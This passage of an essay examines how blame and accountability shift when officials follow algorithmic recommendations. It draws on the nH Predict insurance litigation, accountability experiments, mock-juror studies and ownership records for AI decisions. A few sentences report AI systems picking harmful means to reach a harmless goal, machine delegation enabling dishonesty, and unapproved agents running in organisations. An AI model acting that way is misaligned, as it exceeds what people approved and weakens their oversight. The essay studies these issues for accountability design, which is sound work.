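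In an article in the *Academy of Management Review* (2021), Power applies this idea to the audit trail. People who regularly have to leave traces of their work start to anticipate how those traces will look, and in time they come to see their own performance in those terms. This is a theory of how auditing spreads and doesn't measure how much work is lost, but it fits J.M.'s morning. Ringing the claimant to ask about her pay dates might have exposed the error, but the agency's log has no field for a call, and an officer with a queue to clear will tend to do what the log can show.

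### Lawyers, insurers and the queue

Courts have sometimes given organisations strong reasons to document a process. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving its sale. The price was well above the shares' trading price, but the directors had approved it after a two-hour meeting, without seeing documents that supported the valuation. Afterwards, boards routinely bought a "fairness opinion" from an investment bank before a sale. Such an opinion may improve the decision, but it also gives the directors something to show a court, which benefits them even if nobody reads it closely.

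Lawyers may also prefer to keep some things out of the record. If an official types "I doubt this figure" and accepts it anyway, the claimant's solicitor may later read the comment aloud. An entry that records only "accepted" leaves much less to quote. Liability insurance policies also commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so an agency with such a policy would have to be careful about encouraging staff to write frankly about mistakes.

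It is less clear how much the law worries individual officials. In the German survey, few managers gave legal consequences as a reason for their defensive decisions. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, treat the fear of personal loss as central to why officials avoid a useful decision, either by doing nothing or by taking a different one. Part of their evidence comes from insurance data. The level of worry may well depend on how easily a country's courts can make an official pay.

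The most obvious incentive is workload. Suppose the tool produces 300 recommendations a day. Checking them for ten minutes each would take 50 hours, or a day's work for about seven officers, while one officer could check them all in 40 minutes by spending eight seconds on each. If the agency has budgeted for one officer, it has in effect decided that most files will go unread, whatever the manual requires. The log then lets the agency claim the savings from automation while still telling claimants that a person decided.

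### The nH Predict case

A dispute in American health insurance shows several of these incentives. More than 31 million people have had Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people, through private Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth Group runs more of these plans than any other insurer. The insurer pays when a patient goes from hospital to a nursing home for rehabilitation, so a shorter stay costs it less.

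In 2020 UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a company that managed such stays for its plans and for other insurers. NaviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate the length of stay and a discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described how managers used these estimates in 2023 articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

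Case managers gathered the medical records, ran the tool and decided whether to press for more care or recommend stopping payment. A doctor employed as a medical reviewer made the final decision. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the tool projected. In 2023 it lowered the limit to less than 1%.

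NaviHealth calculated the figure across a case manager's patients as a group. If the tool projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. A single patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would put the case manager over the target unless others went home early. Case managers could still ask for more time, but doing so would worsen their own figures, and a doctor might refuse the request anyway. As in J.M.'s table, disagreement carried a penalty, which here appeared in a staff appraisal.

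NaviHealth's training documents instructed case managers to discuss the discharge date with patients and nursing homes at set points, and managers logged and audited every interaction. One case manager with 27 patients, whose list had recently grown to 40, said it was impossible to do everything properly for all of them. Supervisors also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said she was told her appeals were too high. NaviHealth later dismissed her for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documentation late. She said her caseload had caused the delays.

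Lynch used to tell angry families that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. UnitedHealth defends itself in much the same way, saying that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria and that nH Predict is only a guide to help patients and carers plan. A spokesperson added that the 1% target was one of several measures, that supervisors did not judge anyone on it alone, and that it did not apply to an individual patient's care.

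The company can fairly say that many patients prefer to be at home, where infection is less likely, and that some nursing homes used to keep people longer than necessary to earn more. One former care coordinator supported the tool for those reasons. But the point about doctors is not conclusive, because the doctor worked from a case prepared by someone with a target. In 2021 staff complained that one medical reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of that complaint and trained its reviewers to read every document.

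The documents about the targets are the strongest part of this reporting. The evidence about how staff experienced the targets comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous and one of whom had been dismissed. None of this evidence proves that a particular doctor stopped a particular payment because of the 1% figure. A complete log of the case wouldn't prove it either, because it would contain the tool's date and the doctor's decision, while the target would be in a personnel file.

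### Where the lawsuit stands

Gene Lokken's family sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, recounts that Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's insurance business, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

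In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law ruled out most of the claims. As The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports, he let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract. These claims survived because the insurer's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The question for the court is whether UnitedHealthcare kept that promise, so the company will have to support its defence that doctors made the decisions.

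In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the nH Predict tool works and whether its makers designed it to supplant doctors' judgement. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to begin with a narrow inquiry into whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The order also covers performance reviews, pay and discipline for the staff and medical directors who made recommendations, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce its AI Review Board's documents about the tool and its projections of the money it would save by buying naviHealth, but not the tool's source code.

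The requested material is almost exactly what a decision log leaves out. The company objected that some of the requests rested on the "faulty premise" that it used nH Predict to decide coverage. The judge replied that the parties could argue about that later.

The often-repeated "90% error rate" is the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure can't be taken as the error rate for all denials. The court's order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the targets or anything else that changed.

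The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone in the same position. On 1 September 2026 it let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The amendment concerns the filed-rate doctrine, which limits damages that would in effect alter a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had argued that it came more than a year too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). No court has ruled on whether nH Predict or a doctor made the decisions.

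### Judging the process or the outcome

The obvious remedy for defensive decisions is to stop punishing people for bad luck. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer recommend rewarding the quality of the process, because a manager can't control the outcome. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, which means being judged on how one made a decision, from outcome accountability, which means being judged on the result.

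In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked participants to estimate probabilities. Some expected to answer for the procedure they used, some for their accuracy, and some for neither. In one experiment, those who answered for procedure were better calibrated, meaning that the things they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Answering for outcomes mainly made people's estimates noisier.

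Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed this and many other experiments and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

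Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger had shown part of this in 1989 by asking people to justify their views on political questions. Participants who knew whether their listener was liberal or conservative shifted towards the listener's view, while those who didn't know considered more sides of the question. Participants who had already committed themselves to a view became more defensive when they had to justify it.

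J.M.'s position meets few of these conditions. The agency has shown J.M. its preferred answer before J.M. has reached one. The team leader's check on Friday does not cover whether the claimant owes the money. In the experiments, process accountability meant explaining one's reasoning to someone. The agency would probably use the same term for checking that J.M. completed the steps, but the findings give little reason to think such checks improve judgement.

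Even a real demand for reasons can make judgement worse. In another experiment, Tetlock and Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found that holding people accountable for their process worked better than holding them accountable for outcomes when they could reach a good answer by adding up separate clues, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Four-weekly pay is an example of such dependence, because two pay days in a month mean extra income for one claimant and nothing unusual for another.

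Process accountability can also encourage conformity. Shefali Patil, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2017) studied people deciding when to follow a standard practice and when to depart from it. Those judged on how they decided tended to stick to the practice even when they should have abandoned it, while those judged on outcomes tended to abandon it too readily. Group norms could correct either tendency, for instance when people judged on process had colleagues who encouraged them to depart from the practice if they saw a reason to.

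Welton Chang and colleagues ran a much longer test, also published in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. All the accountable groups beat the unaccountable one. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap widened over time. But the process group's explanations were more useful to other people. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

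This seems to conflict with the 1996 finding, but the forecasters had months to see their results and adjust, whereas J.M. rarely finds out whether a claimant owed the money. J.M. could learn from outcome accountability only if the agency investigated a sample of past cases and shared the results. The forecasters were also volunteers predicting world events, with no claimants and no queue, so the results may not fully apply to J.M.'s work.

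NaviHealth's length-of-stay target measured how closely patients' stays matched the tool's estimate, not how carefully a case manager had assessed a patient or how the patient fared after going home. A case manager could meet the target perfectly even when the estimate was wrong.

### What procedure protects

Rules and records also protect people who have done nothing wrong. The German manager who hired the weaker internal candidate gave in to superiors, and nothing in the process prevented them from interfering. If the panel had been required to score each candidate in writing before any discussion, the manager could have pointed to the scores, and the superiors would have had to put their objection on record. A claimant whose neighbour works at the benefits office has a similar interest in rules that make it hard for officers to do favours.

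Some procedures catch mistakes. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. When Ontario told all its hospitals to use such checklists, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 of them, although the hospitals reported that staff almost always completed the list. The two studies differ in many ways, including the hospitals' starting points, but one likely explanation is that some of the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for.

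A record made at the time of a decision also protects people from being judged in hindsight. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described a doctor's decision to operate and told some participants that the patient had recovered and others that he had died. The doctor knew the same facts in both versions, but participants rated the decision as worse when the patient died. Someone who wrote down the odds beforehand can at least show what they were. Hood accepts that the wish to avoid blame can do good by making officials careful.

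For J.M., the benefit depends on whether the agency accepts a good reason for a decision that turns out to be wrong. Suppose J.M. had overridden the recommendation and written that the wages looked four-weekly, but the claimant did owe the £3,180. If the agency treated that as a reasonable mistake, the penalty for J.M. might fall from 10 points to 2. Accepting the recommendation would then be safer only if J.M. thought the tool was less than 67% likely to be wrong, compared with 91% before.

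## Experiments on who is blamed when a person follows a machine's advice

J.M.'s payoff table was based on the assumption that a wrong override causes far more trouble than a wrong acceptance. Experiments can test whether people judge the two mistakes so differently, and whether following a recommendation reduces the blame on the person who follows it. Some researchers ask the person who made the decision how responsible they feel. Others ask onlookers to rate responsibility or let them impose a fine. Still others have people act as jurors and decide whether a professional was at fault. These measures can disagree, since J.M. could feel blameless and still be found at fault by a jury.

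### What the person at the screen feels

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each video then stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system greyed out none, two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. The correct action was available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

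Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two actions and those with six did not differ significantly. People with one action also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less. Their sense of responsibility therefore varied with the two conditions for blame, control and knowledge.

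All four groups rated the developer's responsibility about the same, so the missing responsibility did not shift to the developer. The result for the AI system itself is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

An officer whose screen offers only "accept" is in much the same position as the drone supervisors who had one action. J.M. would probably feel that someone else had made the decision, although the log put J.M.'s name beside every letter. Adding a "reject" button may not help if rejecting achieves nothing. The supervisors could always reject every action, but doing so couldn't save the drone, and those with one action rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted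 to offer such options in place of real ones.

The final round gives some support to that warning. Nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people who had two or more actions available felt more responsible than people who had only one. An officer may therefore sincerely tell an investigator "it was my decision" without having had any control over the result.

The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. People with several actions made more mistakes in the first nine rounds, and some may have been thinking of those crashes when they answered. The questionnaire did not ask about the organisation that employs the overseer, which in J.M.'s case is an obvious candidate for blame.

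### Passing the decision to someone else

Economists often measure blame by letting people fine one another. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play for real money in groups of four. One player divided 20 points. A fair division gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave 9 each to the divider and a partner and 1 each to the other two. The divider could also leave the choice to the partner. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up 1 point to take away up to 7 from the rest of the group.

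Dividers who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points in fines. When they left the choice to the partner and the partner chose unfairly, they lost only 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Dividers behaved as if they expected this, since 56% delegated when fines were possible and 17% did when nobody could impose them.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people fine each player according to how much that player's move raised the chance of the unfair outcome. Based on players' actual choices, that chance was 39% at the start, 40% after the divider delegated, and 100% after the partner chose unfairly, so the partner accounted for 60 of the 61 percentage points of increase. The divider paid about a quarter of the total fines, more than this measure implies, but the measure still predicted fines better than those based on outcomes or intentions.

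The share of responsibility the measure gives J.M. depends on whether the tool's mistake counts as someone's action or as chance. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends recovery in 5% of cases, and officers accept 98% of its recommendations. The chance of a wrong letter is 4.9% before the tool runs, 98% once it has made its mistake, and 100% once J.M. accepts. If the mistake counts as someone's action, perhaps that of the manager who approved the rule, J.M. accounts for about 2% of the increase. If it counts as chance, J.M. bears all the responsibility, because the measure assigns none to chance.

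People blamed dividers less for an unfair division when chance had picked it. In another version of the game, dividers could leave the choice to a die that picked the unfair division 40% of the time. When the die picked it, dividers lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves.

The partner in these games could have chosen a fair division. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, let the partner choose only between two unfair ones. Delegating still reduced the first player's punishment and increased the partner's. The partner avoided the extra punishment only if their whole role was to start a random draw. People may similarly blame an officer for choosing between bad options that someone else designed, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

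In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) compared human and machine delegates. Participants solved ten picture puzzles and then decided whether another player's pay would depend on their own score or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some and, for others, an algorithm that the researchers had set to perform as well as the people in the room. The affected player could then reward or punish the participant who had made that decision.

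Delegators fared significantly better with a machine than with a person when the delegate did badly, but the type of delegate made no difference when it did well. Delegators don't seem to have anticipated this advantage, because they were not significantly more willing to delegate to a machine.

A machine may also make it easier to do something wrong. Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in 2025 in which participants could earn more by misreporting die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% stayed honest. The experiments measured behaviour, not blame, but they are relevant to reading logs. Someone who sets a goal of "more profit" never has to type a false number, so a record of their instructions would not contain one.

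### What onlookers say

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a study summarised by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, asked people about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare that appeared racially biased. Participants held the decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. But advice from a human reduced the decision-maker's responsibility by about as much. On this evidence, having had advice would reduce the blame on J.M., whether the advice came from software or a colleague.

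In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed or ignored advice to behave selfishly or generously. When someone followed selfish advice, participants shifted slightly more of the responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one. The gap was about two points on a scale where individual answers typically varied by 25 or more. In the published version, participants punished the decision-maker equally heavily whether the advice came from a human or an AI.

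*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) seems to contradict the MIT result. When a team's work had a morally bad outcome, participants held a human member more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person. The paper proposes that this difference is related to how autonomous each member appears. Participants may see an AI teammate as a tool the human was using, but a human colleague as someone who could have objected.

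People can also put most of the blame on the machine, at least when it acts without approval. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal. The system chose harmful means to reach it and lost money. On average, participants rated the system's ability to foresee the loss at 68 and the user's at 38. They also thought the loss would have been less likely without the system than without the user. Unlike J.M., who approved the letter, this user never approved the harmful step. Adding an approval click to an automated process could therefore increase the blame on the person who clicks, even if the click prevents very few mistakes.

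In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy report two survey experiments with representative American samples. They tested whether judges escape blame by following an algorithm and attract it by defying one. Neither effect appeared overall, and algorithms did not differ significantly from other sources of advice. However, people who generally trusted elites blamed a judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm, and respondents who thought a judge had given up the job of deciding by agreeing with it also assigned more blame. Readers may therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same log even when there is no effect on average.

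### What mock jurors decide

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much higher, non-standard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

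When the tool recommended the standard dose, physicians who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and those who rejected it scored 3.87. When it recommended the non-standard dose, those who accepted scored 5.09 and those who rejected scored 4.55. Physicians who rejected the non-standard dose to give standard care therefore gained no protection.

In these averages, physicians who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the tool had recommended it and 4.55 if it hadn't, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for physicians who gave the non-standard dose (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose rather than the non-standard one raised the score by only 0.68 points, whether or not the physician had followed the tool, so participants cared more about whether the physician had followed the tool than about whether the dose was the usual one.

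Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The pattern held among 1,202 Americans, but the tool's agreement now raised ratings by only 0.42 points. This may not reflect a change in opinion, because the question and instructions differed slightly. The researchers also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03).

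In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

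Participants became more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learned how often the system made mistakes. When both the radiologist and the system had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks that people who aren't told this treat AI as if it were infallible. That would explain why learning about the mistakes made participants more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicted the system, but it is less clear why it helped one who agreed with it. Perhaps participants concluded that a bleed both had missed was difficult to see.

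In a follow-up in *Nature Health* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues varied how a radiologist worked with an AI system. The 282 participants read one of two versions of a case in which the system correctly warned of a bleed but the radiologist reported none, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the warning. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the warning and again afterwards. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

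AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the figure for two readings was close to the earlier figure for no AI. The second reading seems to have removed the penalty for disagreeing with the system, but not the blame for missing the bleed. This was one hypothetical case, and nobody knows whether two readings would help if the AI also missed the bleed. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein acknowledged that reading every scan twice takes longer.

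Mock jurors may also blame the machine itself, which cannot pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harms such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. Participants could assign percentages to the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. About 36% gave the system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

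Three participants had initially divided blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. One moved the system's 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their original shares, ending with 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which reduced the company's share from 40%.

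Blame was misallocated in 71 of the 97 divisions that had included the system (73%) if the company ought to answer for everything its system does, as an employer usually must for an employee. The figure is 26 out of 95 (27%) if spreading the blame in proportion is fair. The researchers had no comparison group that answered the same question twice, so some of these changes may be second thoughts. But the result should worry anyone who keeps a log like J.M.'s, in which the tool "calculates" and "flags" as though it were a member of staff. Readers who first blame the tool may later shift some of that blame to the officer, or to a claimant who "should have checked" her payments.

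### Why the results differ

| Study | Who judged | What varied | Which way blame moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | The person deciding | Number of available actions | Away from the person, if only one was available |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Players who could impose fines | Deciding or delegating | From delegator to delegate |
| Oexl and Grossman | Players who could punish | Deciding or delegating, with no fair option for the delegate | From delegator to delegate |
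| Feier and colleagues | Players who could reward or punish | Human or machine delegate | Away from the delegator, if a machine failed |
| *The Algorithm Let Them Do It* | Onlookers | Whether AI or a human advised | Away from the decision-maker, with either |
| *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment* | People who could punish | Human or AI adviser | Slightly towards the decision-maker with AI; punishment unchanged |
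| *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* | Onlookers | Human or AI teammate | Towards the person, with an AI teammate |
| Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy | Survey respondents | Judge followed or defied an algorithm | No overall change |
| Tobia and colleagues; Tacconelli and colleagues | Mock jurors; physicians | Physician accepted or rejected advice | Towards physicians who rejected standard advice |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2025 | Mock jurors | Whether AI found the bleed | Towards radiologists who contradicted correct AI |
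| Bernstein and colleagues, 2026 | Mock jurors | One reading or two | Away from radiologists who read twice |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mock jurors | Whether the AI system could bear fault | Often from the system to the user or victim |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons. The MIT study compared a person who had AI advice with a person who had none, while the study of teams compared an AI partner with a human one. Both results could be right, since J.M. may get less blame than an officer who acted without advice but more than one who followed a colleague's advice. The MIT finding that both kinds of advice helped about equally doesn't quite fit, though the difference in the experiment on selfish advice was small enough to go undetected in another study.

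The medical experiments varied whether the professional agreed with the tool. The physicians and radiologists who disagreed rejected correct advice, and participants already knew that the patient had been harmed, so overriding the tool was bound to look worse. Judges did not face a similar penalty in the survey by Ozer and colleagues, perhaps because people expect a judge to exercise independent judgement, but this is a guess.

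Punishment also depends on whether anyone else is available to punish. Bartling and Fischbacher's players could fine the partner instead of the divider, and most of the fines went to the partner. In the puzzle experiment, the affected player could punish only the person who had chosen the delegate, so the penalty depended on how the player felt about the failure. Players may have seen an algorithm's errors as bad luck and a human delegate's errors as a sign that the person had chosen badly.

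The brain-bleed figures allow a rough check on J.M.'s payoff table. If the only downside for J.M. is the risk of losing in court, at 50% after a wrong acceptance and 75% after a wrong override, accepting is safer until J.M. thinks the tool is 60% likely to be wrong. In the table, that threshold is 91%. The experiments support the table's finding that J.M. has an incentive to accept, but suggest that fear of a jury alone would create a much weaker incentive than the table shows.

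### Few experiments vary the log

None of these experiments showed people different logs of the same conduct. Participants learned what the professional had done from a short story, whereas an investigator with J.M.'s log has to infer it from the word "accepted" and a few timestamps. Experiments that vary the log seem rare.

The 2026 radiology experiment comes closest, but it varied both what the radiologist did and what the jurors learned. Its result still suggests how much a missing log entry could matter. If a hospital's system stored only the final report, a jury might think that a radiologist who had read the scan twice had read it only once.

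A direct test would keep J.M.'s conduct the same and change only the log entry. Some participants could see "accepted" while others see "J.M. decided that the claimant owed £3,180". The log could include or omit the eight seconds, the contents of the screen and the tool's error rate. It could also list only the tool, or name the manager who approved the rule about pay dates. Participants would divide the blame among J.M., the manager, the agency and the claimant. Comparing their answers would show whether naming the manager reduces J.M.'s share.

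## Naming the person who answers for a decision

The benefits agency's log names only J.M., but at least two other people made decisions that led to the £3,180 demand. A manager, R.K., approved the rule that misread the claimant's pay dates. The head of service, D.A., chose the tool and gave one officer 300 recommendations a day to check. (All three people are invented.) Each made a different decision, so the record should state what each named person decided.

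| Person | What they decided | What their name should mean | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.M., reviewer of the case | To accept this demand | "I examined this case and thought the claimant owed the money" | What the screen showed, and J.M.'s reason |
| R.K., owner of the rule | How the tool counts wages | "I checked that this rule works for the people whose wages it reads" | Tests on different pay patterns, known errors |
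| D.A., executive who deployed the tool | To use the tool, with one officer checking | "The tool is suitable, and staff have the time and power to correct it" | Business case, staffing plan, warnings received |

R.K. had by far the best chance of preventing the error. Someone paid every four weeks has at least 13 pay days a year, so at least one month must contain two, and the rule would get every such claimant's income wrong at least once a year. R.K. could have caught all of these mistakes by asking one question before approving the rule, whereas J.M. would have had to catch them one letter at a time.

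The agency can log the rule's version number with each case instead of printing three names on every line. The version number leads to the record of R.K.'s approval, which leads to the record of D.A.'s decision to use the tool. Both records should name whoever held the post at the time and whoever holds it now. If R.K. has left, the successor isn't to blame for the rule but still has to explain it and fix it.

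J.M.'s line in the table depends on D.A.'s. If D.A. gave J.M. eight seconds per case, J.M. could not honestly sign the statement about examining the case, and the log should record only that J.M. released the letter.

### A record made before the decision

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a way of recording who owns a decision. They wrote it mainly for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, but they want banks, hospitals and ministries to keep the same kind of record. Staff would start it before anyone acts on the decision, and it would have five parts. For R.K.'s approval of the pay rule, they might look like this:

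1. **Who supplied the evidence.** An analyst reports that the rule agreed with officers' own calculations in 200 past cases.
2. **Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said.** A payroll specialist objects that all 200 claimants were paid monthly.
3. **Who decided.** R.K. approves the rule and answers the objection in writing.
4. **Whether anyone could still stop the decision and undo it.** The agency can switch the rule off, but it can't recall a letter that goes out one second after an officer accepts.
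5. **What happened afterwards.** The agency adds the complaints, refunds and corrections as they come in.

The fourth part might have led the agency to hold each day's letters until the evening, which would have given J.M. a few hours to change an acceptance.

Rosenbacke and colleagues attach several conditions. The named person must be senior enough for naming them to matter, and the organisation must not be able to erase the record of responsibility by replacing them. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead. The record must show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. An outside supervisor would read everything, while the public would see a summary without the challenger's name, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it later. But anyone who overrode a warning would be named in public.

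A serious bad outcome, or a credible sign that the process had failed, would trigger a public review of the decision and the conditions in which R.K. made it. Reviewers would check whether people had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the warning and left the critic alone. R.K. could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but could not defend leaving an objection unanswered.

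Without some such consequence, the record only makes the named person answerable. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration." They also warn about organisations that log a real objection after the decision. If the payroll specialist's comment went into the file a week after the rule went live, an investigator would learn that somebody had disagreed, but not whether the objection could have changed anything. The log therefore needs separate times for the objection and the approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also count the decisions that changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than counting those that someone stopped outright.

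They want such a record for every decision that involves an advanced system. That seems unrealistic for routine work, since an agency with 300 recommendations a day can't find 300 independent challengers. It makes more sense to keep the full record for R.K.'s approval, which affects thousands of people, and a much shorter one for each letter.

The case for the scheme is mostly analogy. The paper lists fifty older devices, from the football referee to the product recall, but concedes that neither these nor the theories it draws on prove that its measures will work. Three of its four authors disclose that they also develop tools for this kind of decision review. The paper also accepts that too much personal exposure recreates J.M.'s original problem, because it pushes people towards whichever decision is easiest to defend.

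### The Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulation already holds named senior people accountable. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported that an "accountability firewall" had protected senior bankers from the consequences of misconduct below them, partly because so many decisions were made collectively. The Senior Managers Regime followed, applying to banks from 2016 and later to insurers and most other financial firms.

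Under the regime, regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. The firm writes a statement of each manager's responsibilities, and a bank must also keep a map of how these fit together, so that gaps are easier to see. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government abandoned it.

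In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many customers could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier running the move, and had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. D.A. would be in a similar position after accepting a vendor's word that the recovery tool handled every pay pattern.

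In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, nearly all the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, though they were describing themselves to their regulator. The regime is better than J.M.'s log at identifying who answers for a decision, but it does little to show who examined an individual customer's case, which is the log's strength. An agency borrowing the idea would therefore still need a record of each case.

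### An owner for each agent

An AI agent can take a series of actions without a person approving each one, and may keep doing so long after the person who set it up has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the agent keeps the instruction but not the purpose behind it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the researchers advise treating its figures as rough.

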